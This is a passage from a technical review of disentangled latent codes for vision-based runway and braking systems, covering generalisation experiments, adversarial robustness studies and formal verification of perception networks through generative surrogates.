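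One of their own results suggests that this explanation is incomplete. When every image contained a single circle and no training image had one in the middle, the encoder still placed central circles correctly, even though a circle's horizontal and vertical positions affect the same pixels. The missing positions lay between familiar ones, so interpolation may have been enough. When the images contained either a triangle or a square, and one of the shapes never appeared in the middle during training, the encoder failed. Shape may be difficult because it has no intermediate values, but a VAE variant with discrete coordinates for such factors also failed on unseen combinations of shape and position.

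Offset and yaw both move the sidelines, but they are continuous, so a small gap surrounded by training pictures resembles the circle experiment. A new kind of surface marking that the encoder has seen only from the right is more like the missing squares. The team should probably include pictures of each kind of runway and weather from positions across the whole operating range, even if it can't cover every combination.

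### How the results fit together

| Experiment | What was new in the test | Had the encoder seen it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locatello and colleagues | Values of one factor | Yes | More disentangled codes did better |
| Dittadi and colleagues | Cube colours, for the predictor | Yes | More disentangled codes did better, especially with trees |
| Dittadi and colleagues | Cube colours, for the whole model | No | Weak benefit with trees |
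| Dittadi and colleagues | Real photographs | No | Little or no benefit |
| Montero and colleagues (2021) | One small group of combinations | No | All models succeeded |
| Montero and colleagues (2021) | A whole range of combinations | No | All models failed |
| Montero and colleagues (2021) | Values outside the range | No | All models failed |
| Montero and colleagues (2022) | Combinations of factors that affect separate pixels | No | Highly disentangled models succeeded |

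The favourable results come mainly from tests in which the encoder had trained on images like those in the test set. Its code for the test images was therefore still meaningful, and disentanglement helped the predictor use the right part of it. When an image is unlike those in the training set, the encoder can encode it incorrectly, even if its code for the training images is well organised.

For the same reason, Valentin's argument about spurious correlations is most convincing when the training images cover the conditions in which the model will be used and the correlation exists only in the labelled subset.

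### What generalising to new combinations requires

These experiments start from a disentangled code and test whether it generalises. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) instead assume that a model generalises to every combination and prove what structure its code must have.

They consider a fixed encoder and a linear classifier for each factor. Each of the $k$ factors has two values, such as left or right of centre. The classifiers train on some of the $2^k$ combinations and must meet three requirements:

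- Some code exists for every combination of answers.
- Classifiers trained on any permitted training set give the right answer for every combination.
- Classifiers trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for the same picture.

The theorem covers two families of permitted training sets. One consists of all sets that contain just over half of the combinations. The other consists of sets with one starting combination and the $k$ combinations that differ from it in a single factor. If training uses gradient descent on the standard logistic loss, the code $z_c$ for combination $c$ must satisfy

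$$z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i} \qquad \text{and} \qquad (u_{i,1}-u_{i,0}) \perp (u_{j,1}-u_{j,0}) \quad \text{for } i \neq j$$

Here $u_{i,0}$ and $u_{i,1}$ are fixed vectors for the two values of factor $i$. Linearity, the condition on the left, means that changing a factor moves the code by the same amount in the same direction, whatever the values of the other factors. Orthogonality, the condition on the right, means that changing different factors moves the code in perpendicular directions.

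The proof uses the fact that gradient descent on this loss approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. Because the probabilities must be equal, every training point lies on the edge of that margin, so changing one factor doesn't affect the output of another factor's classifier. Each classifier's weights also point along the change caused by its own factor. The changes caused by different factors must therefore be perpendicular.

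Without orthogonality, a classifier can fail on a combination missing from its training data. For example, let $a$ be 1 when an aircraft is on the right of the runway and −1 when it is on the left, let $s$ be 1 in the afternoon and −1 in the morning, and let the code be $(a+0.6s,\ s)$. The training pictures cover every combination except right in the morning. In the afternoon, the first coordinate is 1.6 on the right and −0.4 on the left, so the widest-margin boundary is halfway between them, at 0.6. An aircraft on the right in the morning has a first coordinate of 0.4, so the classifier places it on the left. If the coefficient of $s$ were 0.3 instead of 0.6, the classifier would answer correctly, but with less than half the usual margin, so it would be less confident than it should be.

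In this setting, a linear and orthogonal code is also enough for the classifiers to generalise. Uselis and colleagues also prove that the code needs at least as many coordinates as there are factors, however many values each factor has.

### How this differs from disentanglement

If each factor has its own coordinate for every combination, the code is linear and orthogonal, but a linear and orthogonal code need not give each factor its own coordinate. For example, the code $(a+s,\ a-s)$ has a DCI score of 0, yet it is linear and orthogonal because $a$ moves it along $(1, 1)$ and $s$ moves it along $(1, -1)$, which are perpendicular. A rotation can turn any linear and orthogonal code into one that keeps each factor in its own block of coordinates, so the condition is disentanglement up to a rotation. This explains why the linear head in the earlier calculation worked on $(a+s,\ a-s)$ and the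 tree did not.

The condition must also hold for combinations missing from the training set. Montero and colleagues' encoders were disentangled on the training combinations but not on the unseen ones, so the encoders' failures don't contradict the theorem. The failures show that meeting the condition on familiar pictures does not guarantee that it holds elsewhere. Uselis and colleagues take the encoder as given, so they don't show how to train one that meets the condition on new combinations.

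The theorem applies only partly to the runway head, because the head predicts a number. If its labelled pictures vary in every factor and the code is linear, ordinary regression can correct for a leak even when the directions are not perpendicular. Perpendicular directions matter again when a style factor never changes in the labelled pictures, as in the example with morning measurements. Uselis and colleagues also describe their requirement that probabilities be identical as an idealisation. A model that violates it slightly may still be useful.

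### Whether large vision models meet the condition

Uselis and colleagues measured how closely several families of pretrained models meet the condition. These include CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. For each factor value, the researchers averaged the codes of all images with that value. After discarding the parts of the codes that linear classifiers for the factors did not use, they calculated how much of the variation between images the sum of these averages could explain.

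The averages explained 40% to 60% of the variation on three sets of images, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The directions for different factors were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 for an untrained network. These models therefore only partly meet the condition, and are closer to orthogonality than to linearity.

To measure generalisation, the researchers trained linear classifiers on a random 10% of the combinations of factor values and tested them on other combinations. Models with more linear codes were more accurate on all three sets of images, and the same trend appeared when the classifiers came from text descriptions instead of labelled images. This test is milder than removing every square from the right-hand side, because a random sample usually contains something similar to each missing combination. The encoders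 were also fixed beforehand, so the test mainly measures how well the classifiers can use an existing code.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, meant to make a network give the wrong answer. Some researchers expect disentanglement to help because they believe that attacks exploit spurious patterns. If the content block ignores those patterns, an attacker has fewer to exploit. However, consistency concerns natural changes in style, such as a change in the weather, and does not prevent a faint pattern of pixels from changing the offset code directly.

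Ness, Marijan and Bose (*Measuring the Effect of Causal Disentanglement on the Adversarial Robustness*, 2023) compared four image classifiers that try to separate features that determine the label (roughly, content) from features that merely accompany it, such as the background (roughly, style). They trained each classifier on three standard image datasets and attacked it in seven ways, with full access to its weights. They measured separation as one minus the distance correlation between the two parts of the learned representation. Distance correlation is 0 only when two variables are independent, so it also detects nonlinear dependence.

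Among the 12 trained models, those with greater separation tended to lose less accuracy under attack. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.82, which Ness and colleagues call strong evidence that causally disentangled codes improve robustness. The results for CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, suggest a different explanation.

| Classifier | Separation | Normal accuracy | Average accuracy under attack | Trained on attacked images? |
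|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMA | 0.93 | 35.1% | 23.3% | No |
| CausalAdv | 0.85 | 80.5% | 45.4% | Yes |
| DICE | 0.33 | 79.3% | 39.7% | Yes |
| CaaM | 0.06 | 83.6% | 4.5% | No |

CausalAdv and DICE, both trained on attacked images, were the most accurate under attack. DICE was almost as accurate as CausalAdv, with much less separation. CAMA lost few percentage points, partly because its accuracy was already low before the attack. Separation had no statistically significant correlation with the level of accuracy under attack.

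The overall correlation also depends heavily on CaaM, which was built to recognise objects in unusual surroundings, not to resist attacks. Without CaaM's three results, the correlation in the published figures is about 0.48 in magnitude, which could be due to chance with only nine models. CAMA is the best evidence for a benefit, since it lost only about a third of its CIFAR10 accuracy under attack despite not being trained on attacks. But it is also the only VAE of the four and has a different architecture, so disentanglement may not be the reason.

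Ness and colleagues caution that four designs and three fairly simple data sets don't support firm conclusions. After a certain point in one training run of DICE, accuracy under attack fell while separation kept rising.

### Using the code to search for failures

Even if a disentangled code does not make a predictor more robust, engineers can use it to find the conditions under which a network fails. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) developed this idea as an attack in *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation*. They change one coordinate of the code and decode the result, rather than changing pixels separately. On handwritten digits, they alter the thickness of the pen strokes until a classifier reads a 7 as a 1.

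Let $D$ be the decoder, $F$ the network under attack and $z_i$ the chosen coordinate. The attack looks for the smallest change $\Delta$ such that

$$F\big(D(z_1,\dots,z_i+\Delta,\dots,z_M)\big) \neq y, \qquad |\Delta| \le \epsilon$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed. The new image must also remain similar to the original. The attacker does not need to know how $F$ works internally. Wang and colleagues also look for changes that work on many images of the same class, and call the share of images affected the fooling rate.

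A runway team could use the same method for testing:

1. Encode a real picture with a measured position.
2. Keep the content codes fixed, change one style coordinate in small steps, and decode each result.
3. Give each generated picture to the network under test, and record the smallest change that moves its estimated offset by more than half a metre.
4. Repeat this for many pictures and count how often the same change causes an error.
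5. Collect real pictures under the conditions that cause the most errors, and check whether the network fails on those too.

If lowering the sun causes errors in most pictures, the team has found a systematic weakness that it can describe and perhaps correct with more training data. Errors found by a pixel attack are seldom so easy to explain. The network being tested doesn't need to use the disentangled code.

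The result depends on the decoder. If changing the style coordinate also moves the runway, a change in the network's answer may be correct, so the team should check the decoder for this first. The decoder may also fail to generate unfamiliar combinations. In experiments by Montero and colleagues, the more disentangled models replaced unseen shapes with familiar ones. A similar decoder might generate an ordinary runway surface instead of an unusual one, and the team would then wrongly conclude that the network had passed.

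### Whether disentanglement causes the improvement

Most of the favourable evidence consists of correlations between disentanglement scores and accuracy across trained models. The scores are imperfect, and a third property could raise both the scores and accuracy. In Dittadi and colleagues' study, for example, the cube's rotation and the angle of the lower joint were the hardest factors to capture, probably because they change few pixels. A model that captures them better can score higher on disentanglement and also support more accurate predictions. Among the models trained on pairs, those with better scores did have lower reconstruction losses.

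Dittadi and colleagues chose which models to train with noise, independently of the other settings, so there is good evidence that the noise caused the improvement on real photographs. They could not assign disentanglement scores this way, because a model's score is a result of its training.

A similar problem affects more recent work on robots. In *GDLAM*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to infer actions from video without action labels. Its code was split into four groups, meant to hold different causes of change in the video, such as camera and object movement. The model's DCI score was 0.88, compared with 0.60 for the best of five earlier models. Robot controllers first trained on its codes completed more tasks, in simulation and on real robots.

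All the models trained on the same data, so Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the grouped code and its training objectives. That is plausible, but the new code also contained more information about the robot's actions than the earlier codes did. The controllers may have improved because of this extra information rather than the grouping.

A more direct test would change only how the code arranges its information. The team could take one trained encoder, mix its coordinates with a fixed rotation, and train identical predictors on the original and rotated codes. The rotation preserves all the information, so any difference in the errors on shifted pictures would come from the arrangement. A linear head that reads the whole code should perform equally well on both, while a decision tree may not.

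To test Valentin's design, the team would rotate content and style together and then let the head read only as many coordinates as the original content block had. If errors grew when the light or the runway changed, that would show that keeping style out of the content block had helped. The comparison should also include an ordinary network trained end to end on the same measured positions. Locatello and colleagues and Dittadi and colleagues did not include one in their tests under shift, so their results show that some learned codes are better than others, but not that a disentangled model fails less often than the network it would replace.

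## Proving properties over latent factors instead of pixels

The value of a formal proof depends on how well the set of pictures it covers matches the conditions of use.

### Why small pixel changes are the wrong set

Valentin calculates that the usual set, one picture plus small changes to its pixels, covers a tiny fraction of all possible pictures. If each of the $d$ pixel values runs from 0 to 1, all possible pictures form a unit cube in $d$ dimensions. A ball of radius 0.1 around one picture extends at most 0.2 along each dimension, so it fills at most $0.2^d$ of the cube. For the 8 by 16 grey pixel pictures that researchers have used in runway proofs, $d$ is 128 and the fraction is at most about $3 \times 10^{-90}$.

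The volume alone exaggerates the problem, because nearly all of the cube consists of static that no camera would record. A proof needs to cover only the pictures that can occur. Balls are the wrong shape to cover these, since ordinary changes in light, such as a low sun, fall outside them. Widening the ball does not help, because if the aircraft moves half a metre, some pixels along the edge line change from black to white. A ball wide enough to include that change includes every possible picture, even those of runways at other offsets, for which the correct answer is different.

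For some changes, engineers can write down a formula. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, put extra layers in front of a network that turn a few parameters, such as hue or angle of rotation, into pixel values. For brightness $\epsilon_b$ and contrast $\epsilon_c$, a pixel $x$ becomes

$$\min(\max((1+\epsilon_c)\,x + \epsilon_b,\ 0),\ 1)$$

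The verification tool then bounds the network's output over a range of $\epsilon_b$ and $\epsilon_c$. This approach certified changes two to three orders of magnitude larger than the same tools could certify after converting the change into a pixel ball. Mohapatra and colleagues also explain that testing a fine grid of values cannot replace verification, because a network that answers correctly at rotations of 30 and 30.00009 degrees could still fail at an angle in between.

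Nobody has such a formula for snow, or for yaw, since turning the camera brings new ground into view. A decoder can learn one from images.

### Joining a decoder to the network under test

Let $g$ be a decoder that draws a picture from a content coordinate $a$ and a style coordinate $s$, and let $f$ be the network under test, which estimates $a$. The tool treats $f(g(a,s))$ as one network with two inputs. Engineers choose a latent box, which is a range for each latent coordinate, and the tool tries to prove that

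$$|f(g(a,s)) - a| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } a \in [a_{\min}, a_{\max}],\ s \in [s_{\min}, s_{\max}]$$

The correct answer for each generated picture is its content coordinate, so the box can span many offsets. In a pixel ball, only the picture at the centre has a known correct answer.

A decoder with two pixels is enough to show the calculation. Let $a$ be offset/10 and $s$ the strength of the light, both from −1 to 1, and let

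$$x_1 = 0.5 + 0.3a + 0.2s, \qquad x_2 = 0.5 - 0.3a + 0.2s$$

Moving right brightens one pixel and darkens the other, while stronger light brightens both. The network computes $(x_1 - x_2)/0.6$, which equals $a$ exactly. The tool has to prove that the network's error stays within half a metre, or 0.05 in these units.

Interval arithmetic replaces every number with a range and computes the smallest and largest possible result of each operation. The calculation below applies it to offsets between 0 and 2 metres in any light.

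1. The inputs are $a \in [0, 0.2]$ and $s \in [-1, 1]$.
2. The pixels are $x_1 \in [0.30, 0.76]$ and $x_2 \in [0.24, 0.70]$.
3. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between $0.30 - 0.70 = -0.40$ and $0.76 - 0.24 = 0.52$.
4. Dividing by 0.6 gives an output between −0.67 and 0.87, or between −6.7 and 8.7 metres.

The true outputs run from 0 to 2 metres, so the bound is far too wide and the result is inconclusive. The error enters at step 3, which combines a dim first pixel with a bright second one, although the same light falls on both.

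Splitting the box into smaller cells tightens the bound on the error. With cells 0.02 wide in $a$ and 0.08 wide in $s$, the bound falls to 0.47 metres and the proof succeeds, but covering every offset in every light takes 2,500 cells. Alternatively, the tool can keep each pixel as a formula in $a$ and $s$. The light then cancels in step 3, and one calculation proves that the error is 0 over the whole range. Leading tools combine the two ideas by bounding intermediate values with linear functions of the inputs and splitting the problem where those bounds are too loose.

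If the network is faulty, the tool can return a counterexample. Suppose a network uses only the first pixel and computes $(x_1 - 0.5)/0.3$, which equals $a + 0.67s$. At $a = 0$ and $s = 1$, it outputs an offset of 6.7 metres. The counterexample is therefore a position on the centreline in the strongest light, a description engineers can act on.

### What the early systems proved

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, verified classifiers along a straight line between two codes, for example as a face turns. The images along this line form a curved path that no simple geometric shape encloses tightly. But in a network with piecewise linear layers, the line becomes a chain of straight segments that a tool can trace. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) retrains the generator slightly so that different kinds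 of change follow perpendicular directions and each corresponds to one segment. Verifying a segment takes little computation, but separate proofs for yaw and lighting do not cover changes in both at once.

*Generate and Verify* (Serrano, Sylla and Warren, 2020) studies a task very close to the runway example, in which a network estimates a vehicle's distance from a lane marker in black-and-white pictures of 16 by 16 pixels. The researchers collected 10,000 pictures in a driving simulator, with the true distance and yaw for each, and trained a small decoder to draw the picture from those two numbers. They then divided a range of distances and yaws into 400 cells and used a solver to try to prove, for each cell, that the estimate was within 25 centimetres of the true distance.

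The solver proved the property for 218 cells, found counterexamples in 56, and was inconclusive on the remaining 126. The counterexamples, each given as a distance and a yaw, showed that the network failed close to the marker when the yaw was negative and about three metres away when it was positive. The calculation took 208 hours for two networks that each had only a few small layers.

In a further experiment, the lane marker had a gap of varying width, which the training labels did not record. The decoder received an extra latent coordinate to represent the gap, trained as in a variational autoencoder. At first, changing this coordinate also changed the viewpoint, so content and style were again not separated. Serrano and colleagues had to limit the encoder's capacity to separate them, which they did by trial and error. With a looser limit of 50 centimetres, the solver proved that the limit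 held in 37% of the cells and found counterexamples in 36%.

In *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues (2021) greatly reduced the computation needed by leaving images out of the calculation. In their system, AuditAI, a classifier and a generator share one encoder. AuditAI starts from a box around an image's latent code and bounds only the part of the classifier that comes after the code. The verified error is the share of test images for which these bounds do not guarantee the correct class. At a verified error of 50% on 100 classes of everyday photographs, the code could vary by 12% of its nominal size, compared with 0.14% for a classifier trained to resist pixel changes.

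The shortcut leaves the encoder out of the proof. Valentin's design would allow the same shortcut, and with a linear head the proof would be trivial, because a linear function is easy to bound over a box. But the proof would not show that the encoder maps a real picture taken in low sun to a code inside the box. AuditAI's results suggest that this gap matters. In a test on pictures of towers, 96 of 1,000 certified images were still vulnerable when the brightness of the actual pixels changed. The check used a bounding method, so some of the 96 may be false alarms.

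### Learned perturbation sets

A decoder can also start from a real picture and change only its style. Wong and Kolter proposed this in 2020 under the name of learned perturbation sets, and Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, used it for formal proofs. The set for a picture $x$ is

$$\mathcal{S}(x) = \{\,G(x,\ \mu(x) + z\,\sigma(x)) : \|z\| \le \delta\,\}$$

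The generator $G$ changes the style of the image $x$ according to the latent $z$. The networks $\mu$ and $\sigma$ give the typical latent for $x$ and its spread, so $\delta$ is the size of the change, measured in standard deviations. Each training pair contains a clean image and an altered one.

Wong and Kolter used a statistical method that guarantees robustness only with high probability. A deterministic proof was difficult because image generators usually end in a smooth S-shaped function, for which most tools had only loose bounds. Wu and colleagues start with loose straight-line bounds and look for a counterexample. If running the real network shows that the counterexample is false, they tighten the bounds around that point and try again.

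The evaluation used 100 correctly classified images for each kind of change. For handwritten digits under shear (a sideways slant), the tool certified 76 images at $\delta = 0.1$ but only 4 at $\delta = 0.2$. For small photographs with added fog, it certified 84 images at $\delta = 0.1$, 64 at $\delta = 0.2$, and 11 at $\delta = 0.5$. Two classifiers trained with different methods had nearly the same accuracy on generated images under shear, at 79% and 80%. However, the tool certified 37% of images for one and 74% for the other at $\delta = 0.1$, a difference that testing alone would not have revealed.

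Despite the paper's title, software produced all the alterations. The latent also has no physical unit, so a proof at $\delta = 0.2$ does not establish how thick the fog may be.

### From single pictures to a whole journey

Small errors can add up, so a bound on the error for each image does not prove that an aircraft stays on the runway. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) verifies the whole loop, in which the camera image informs the steering and the steering changes the next image. It replaces the camera and scene with a generative model, called a perception surrogate.

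Their aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. A network estimates the offset and the heading error (yaw), and a simple rule converts these estimates into a steering angle. The researchers trained a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN) on 10,000 flight-simulator images. The GAN generates an image from the offset, the heading error and two noise latents, which account for differences along the runway such as whether a centreline dash is in view. The proof has four steps.

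1. Divide the range of offsets and headings into 128 by 128 cells.
2. For each cell, bound the steering angle over every state in the cell and every value of the noise latents.
3. Use the equations of motion to list the cells the aircraft could reach next.
4. Mark the cells that lie off the runway, then mark every cell that could lead to a marked one, and repeat until nothing changes.

From any unmarked cell, the aircraft provably stays on the runway. The unmarked cells include every offset on the runway when the heading error is reasonably small. The marked cells on the runway are mostly near an edge with the nose pointing outwards, where the aircraft probably has too little time to turn. Katz and colleagues also proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, with a heading within 10 degrees of straight ahead, reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

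The analysis lets the noise latents change freely from one step to the next, so it includes impossible sequences, such as a centreline that flickers. This makes the proof harder but no less valid. A later change to the latents' range weakens the result slightly. The generator drew visibly flawed pictures when the latents were near the ends of their range of −1 to 1, so the researchers cut it to −0.8 to 0.8 after inspecting their initial results. By their measure of coverage, this removed little of value, but an assessor would want the range fixed in advance.

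Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, list the simplifications that made the earlier proof possible: colour images of 200 by 360 pixels were shrunk to grey ones of 8 by 16, and a small network replaced the original generator. Their method combines the generator, the controller and the equations of motion over several time steps into one large network. This avoids rounding the result up to whole cells after every step, which would make the bounds grow. They verified the taxiing system and introduced a harder benchmark, in which a car must brake before it hits a stationary obstacle.

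### A surrogate with a physical latent

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues applied a new surrogate and a new verification procedure to the braking benchmark. The surrogate is a world model that generates the camera image from the car's state and a few latents, each meant to represent a physical quantity. The colour version has one such latent, the sun's height above the horizon, which ranges from 0 to 90 degrees.

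A linear layer turns the state into a coarse 4 by 4 grid of features, and three further stages enlarge it to 32 by 32. The latents $z$ act only near the end, by rescaling and shifting whole channels of features $h$:

$$(1 + \gamma(z)) \odot h + \beta(z)$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are linear functions of $z$ plus a constant, and $\odot$ multiplies each channel by its own factor. Both functions start at zero, so training begins with a decoder that uses only the state. This design ties the scene's geometry to the state and its appearance to the latents. The latents can brighten or fade patterns already generated from the state, but it is hard to see how they could move a shadow smoothly across the road.

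The researchers chose operations that verification tools can bound tightly. The one awkward step is the product of $\gamma(z)$ and $h$, since both vary. If two quantities $u$ and $w$ have lower limits $u_L$ and $w_L$, then $(u - u_L)(w - w_L) \ge 0$, which gives a linear lower bound on their product:

$$uw \ge u_L w + w_L u - u_L w_L$$

Other pairs of limits give the remaining bounds. For the colour version, the team recorded 13,056 frames from 240 simulated drives, along with the state and the sun's height for each frame. The model has 28,591 parameters and trains in about 30 seconds on one GPU.

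The verification procedure divides the starting distances (0 to 60 metres) and speeds (0 to 30 metres per second) into 10,000 cells. It checks each cell using methods that require increasing amounts of computation.

1. Simulate thousands of random starting states and latents. If any run ends in a collision, mark the whole cell as unsafe.
2. Otherwise, bound the states the car can reach at each step until it has stopped. If the bounds are too loose, optimise them and split the cell.
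3. If that fails, analyse several steps together, as Cai and colleagues did.
4. If that also fails, work backwards from a collision and check whether the reachable states could lead to it.

| Surrogate and verifier | Proved safe | Collision found | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey GAN, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
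| Colour world model, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The new procedure settled the entire grey benchmark, whereas the earlier verifier had left 38% of it open. Working backwards proved the most cells, 3,774 of the 6,536, while analysing several steps together proved only three. In the colour version, the procedure settled over 80% of the cells. Of the 1,825 that remained, it had not yet analysed 1,822, and the researchers estimate that a full run would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

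Most of the collisions provide little evidence about perception. With the benchmark's constants, full braking slows the car at 7.93 m/s², so a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 57 metres to stop. In about 32% of the starting states, the car is too close to stop in time, so no controller could prevent a collision.

The complete result also used the older GAN, not the new world model. That GAN has four noise latents with no physical meaning, each limited to between −0.01 and 0.01, and its images don't resemble the simulator's well. The world model is more faithful and has a physical latent, but it has only the incomplete result. For taxiing, the team trained better surrogates than the earlier GAN but did not repeat the proof with them.

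The colour result also required a simpler perception network than the original benchmark's, which uses attention and is therefore hard to bound. In a comparison with a budget of 10 GPU-hours, the procedure proved 120 cells for the simpler network and 10 for one with attention at the original size. The simpler network was less accurate, with an average distance error of 38 centimetres compared with 17 for the other.

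### How large a network the tools can handle

The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition tests verification tools more broadly. A tool settles a case by proving the property or finding a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition, in which several benchmarks joined a generator to another network. Each tool ran on a single rented server, with at most a few hours for most benchmarks.

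| Networks | Parameters | What varies | Settled by the best tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator of road scenes with a distance estimator | 0.5 to 68 million | Distance and four noise latents | 20 of 21 |
| Taxiing surrogate of Katz and colleagues with its controller | 0.2 million | Offset, heading and two noise latents | 60 of 60 |
| Digit classifier with a learned shear | 0.3 to 0.9 million | Latent code for the shear | 72 of 72 |
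| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |

Tools can now settle some questions about networks with tens of millions of parameters, including large generators, whereas in 2020 Serrano and colleagues needed more than eight days for two tiny networks.

However, the number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The best tool settled only 38 of 60 much harder cases, even though these used small image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. The cases with generators also cover only single pictures and, for the road scenes, small ranges of distance and noise. Proving a property of a whole journey means solving this kind of problem many times, with bounds that widen at each step, which is why even a 32 by 32 picture can take over 1,000 GPU-hours.

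An assessor also has to trust the tool. The winner gave one incorrect answer in the main track, while the fourth-place tool gave 94 that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is for tools to output proofs that others can check.

### What disentanglement contributes

Some of the advantage comes from having a short code, whether or not it is disentangled. The taxiing surrogate has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, although two of them are noise. A short code helps because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of coordinates being split. With 128 slices along each coordinate, two coordinates give 16,384 cells and four give 268 million. A realistic runway needs latents for the sun, the weather, the surface and much else, so its code must be longer than the codes in these benchmarks.

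Disentanglement gives the box a physical meaning. If the two-pixel decoder's code stored $p = a + s$ and $q = a - s$, the smallest box covering offsets between 0 and 2 metres in any light would have both $p$ and $q$ between −1 and 1.2. But this box would also cover offsets from 10 metres left to 12 metres right. For example, $p = q = 1.2$ is an aircraft 12 metres to the right. A network could therefore fail the proof because of positions outside the range the engineers want to cover. If the engineers know the mixture and it is linear, they can undo it with one fixed layer in front of the decoder. An unknown or nonlinear mixture is harder to undo.

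Leakage between content and style has subtler effects. The guarantees a proof needs depend on whether it covers all styles or only some, as the analysis of weak labels showed. Disentanglement also makes counterexamples easier to interpret. A failure at "distance 2.9 metres, yaw 8 degrees" points engineers to a gap in the training data, whereas a failure at a noise value of 0.6 gives them only an image to inspect.

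The systems differ in how they obtained their latents.

| System | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Serrano and colleagues | Distance and yaw, recorded in a simulator | Gap in the line, learned without labels |
| Bharadhwaj and colleagues | The classifier's label | Directions such as pose or brightness, found in trained generators |
| Wu and colleagues | The original picture | Learned from pairs of clean and altered pictures |
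| Katz and colleagues | Offset and heading, recorded in a simulator | Noise |
| Akinwande and colleagues, colour version | Distance, recorded in a simulator | Sun height, recorded in a simulator |

The 2026 world model has a meaningful style latent because a simulator supplied its exact value for every frame, so the model did not have to recover it from weak labels. Wu and colleagues come closest to weak supervision, since their pairs share content and differ in style, but their latents have no names or units. These results therefore show that proofs over physical factors are possible once a decoder has such factors as inputs, but not that factors recovered from video or from pairs with shared factors would be accurate enough.

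To try this, a runway team would first have to measure the sun's height in some pictures, because weak labels usually leave the scale of each coordinate undetermined. The team would use those measurements to translate "10 to 40 degrees" into a range of codes, and any error in the translation would shift the edges of the box. Weakly supervised world models would be a natural starting point because they already tie their codes to physical states.

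### Whether the generator matches the camera

Every proof in this section applies only to images that a generator can produce. If the generator never produces images of wet tarmac, the proof doesn't cover wet tarmac. Producing images that cannot occur is less dangerous, because it mostly causes false alarms. Coverage therefore matters most, meaning whether every real image has a close match among the generated ones.

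Katz and colleagues measured coverage directly. For each training picture $o_i$ with state $s_i$, they used a verification tool to find the distance to the closest picture the generator $G$ can draw:

$$r_i = \min_{z}\,\|G(z, s_i) - o_i\|$$

A distance of 1 is equivalent to one pixel changing from white to black. The generator's recall is the share of pictures with $r_i$ below a chosen limit. Using this measure, the researchers found a serious fault in one candidate generator, which drew only the stretches of runway between centreline dashes, so they chose another. However, they measured recall on the simulator pictures they had used for training, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway.

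Akinwande and colleagues measured average image similarity on separate test frames, using measures that included a structural similarity score, which equals 1 for identical images. Their world model scored 0.82 on the colour braking scenes, compared with 0.49 for the earlier GAN. The comparison somewhat favours the world model, because it received the sun's true height for each frame while the GAN's latents stayed at the middle of their range. A good average can also hide a few conditions that the generator renders badly. The test frames came from a simulator too, and the researchers state that no formal guarantee connects their surrogate to a real camera.

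To test whether generated pictures look real to people, Bharadhwaj and colleagues showed online workers pairs of real and generated chest X-rays and asked which was real. For small changes to the code, the workers were right about half the time, as expected by chance. For the largest changes they were right more than 70% of the time, so the researchers advise against reporting proofs for that range. But a network may react to details that people overlook. Comparing the tested network's estimates for real and generated pictures of the same state is more informative, and Katz and colleagues and Akinwande and colleagues also did this.

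A team can build the measured gap into the proof by allowing a small pixel change $\eta$ on top of each generated picture:

$$|f(g(a,s) + \eta) - a| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } (a,s) \text{ in the box and every } \|\eta\| \le r$$

If a real picture taken at offset $a$ lies within $r$ of some generated picture with the same offset, the proof also covers the real picture. Pixel balls are useful here because they only have to cover the generator's errors, not changes in the weather. Katz and colleagues suggested combining the two kinds of change as future work. The drawback is that every pixel becomes an input again, and a poor generator needs a large $r$, for which the proof may fail.

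The team still has to estimate $r$ from real pictures with measured offsets, so this part of the argument is statistical. If it checks 300 independent landings and every picture lies within $r$, it can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of landings contain a picture outside that margin. This bound applies only to landings under the same mix of conditions as the 300. The team counts landings rather than pictures because pictures from one landing are too alike to count separately.

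In separate work from 2025, Peper and colleagues proposed linking proof and validation more closely by describing the perception system's errors with ranges of probabilities instead of a fixed limit. They verify the whole system against those ranges, then use data from the new environment to estimate how far the ranges still hold. The guarantee is a probability that can fall when conditions change, whereas a proof that assumes a fixed limit stops applying once any error exceeds that limit. A system can also check each picture while running and reject those that look unlike anything the proof covered.

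## Monitoring and certifying a vision-based landing system

In addition to proofs about generated images, a safety case for a landing system needs evidence that the system works in the conditions in which it will fly, and a way to catch its errors in flight.

### What regulators ask for

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) says it expects evidence that an AI-based system performs its intended function safely and reliably within a declared operational domain. That includes tests of robustness and generalisation, controls on how developers select and label data, and a way to detect degraded performance or drifting data after deployment.

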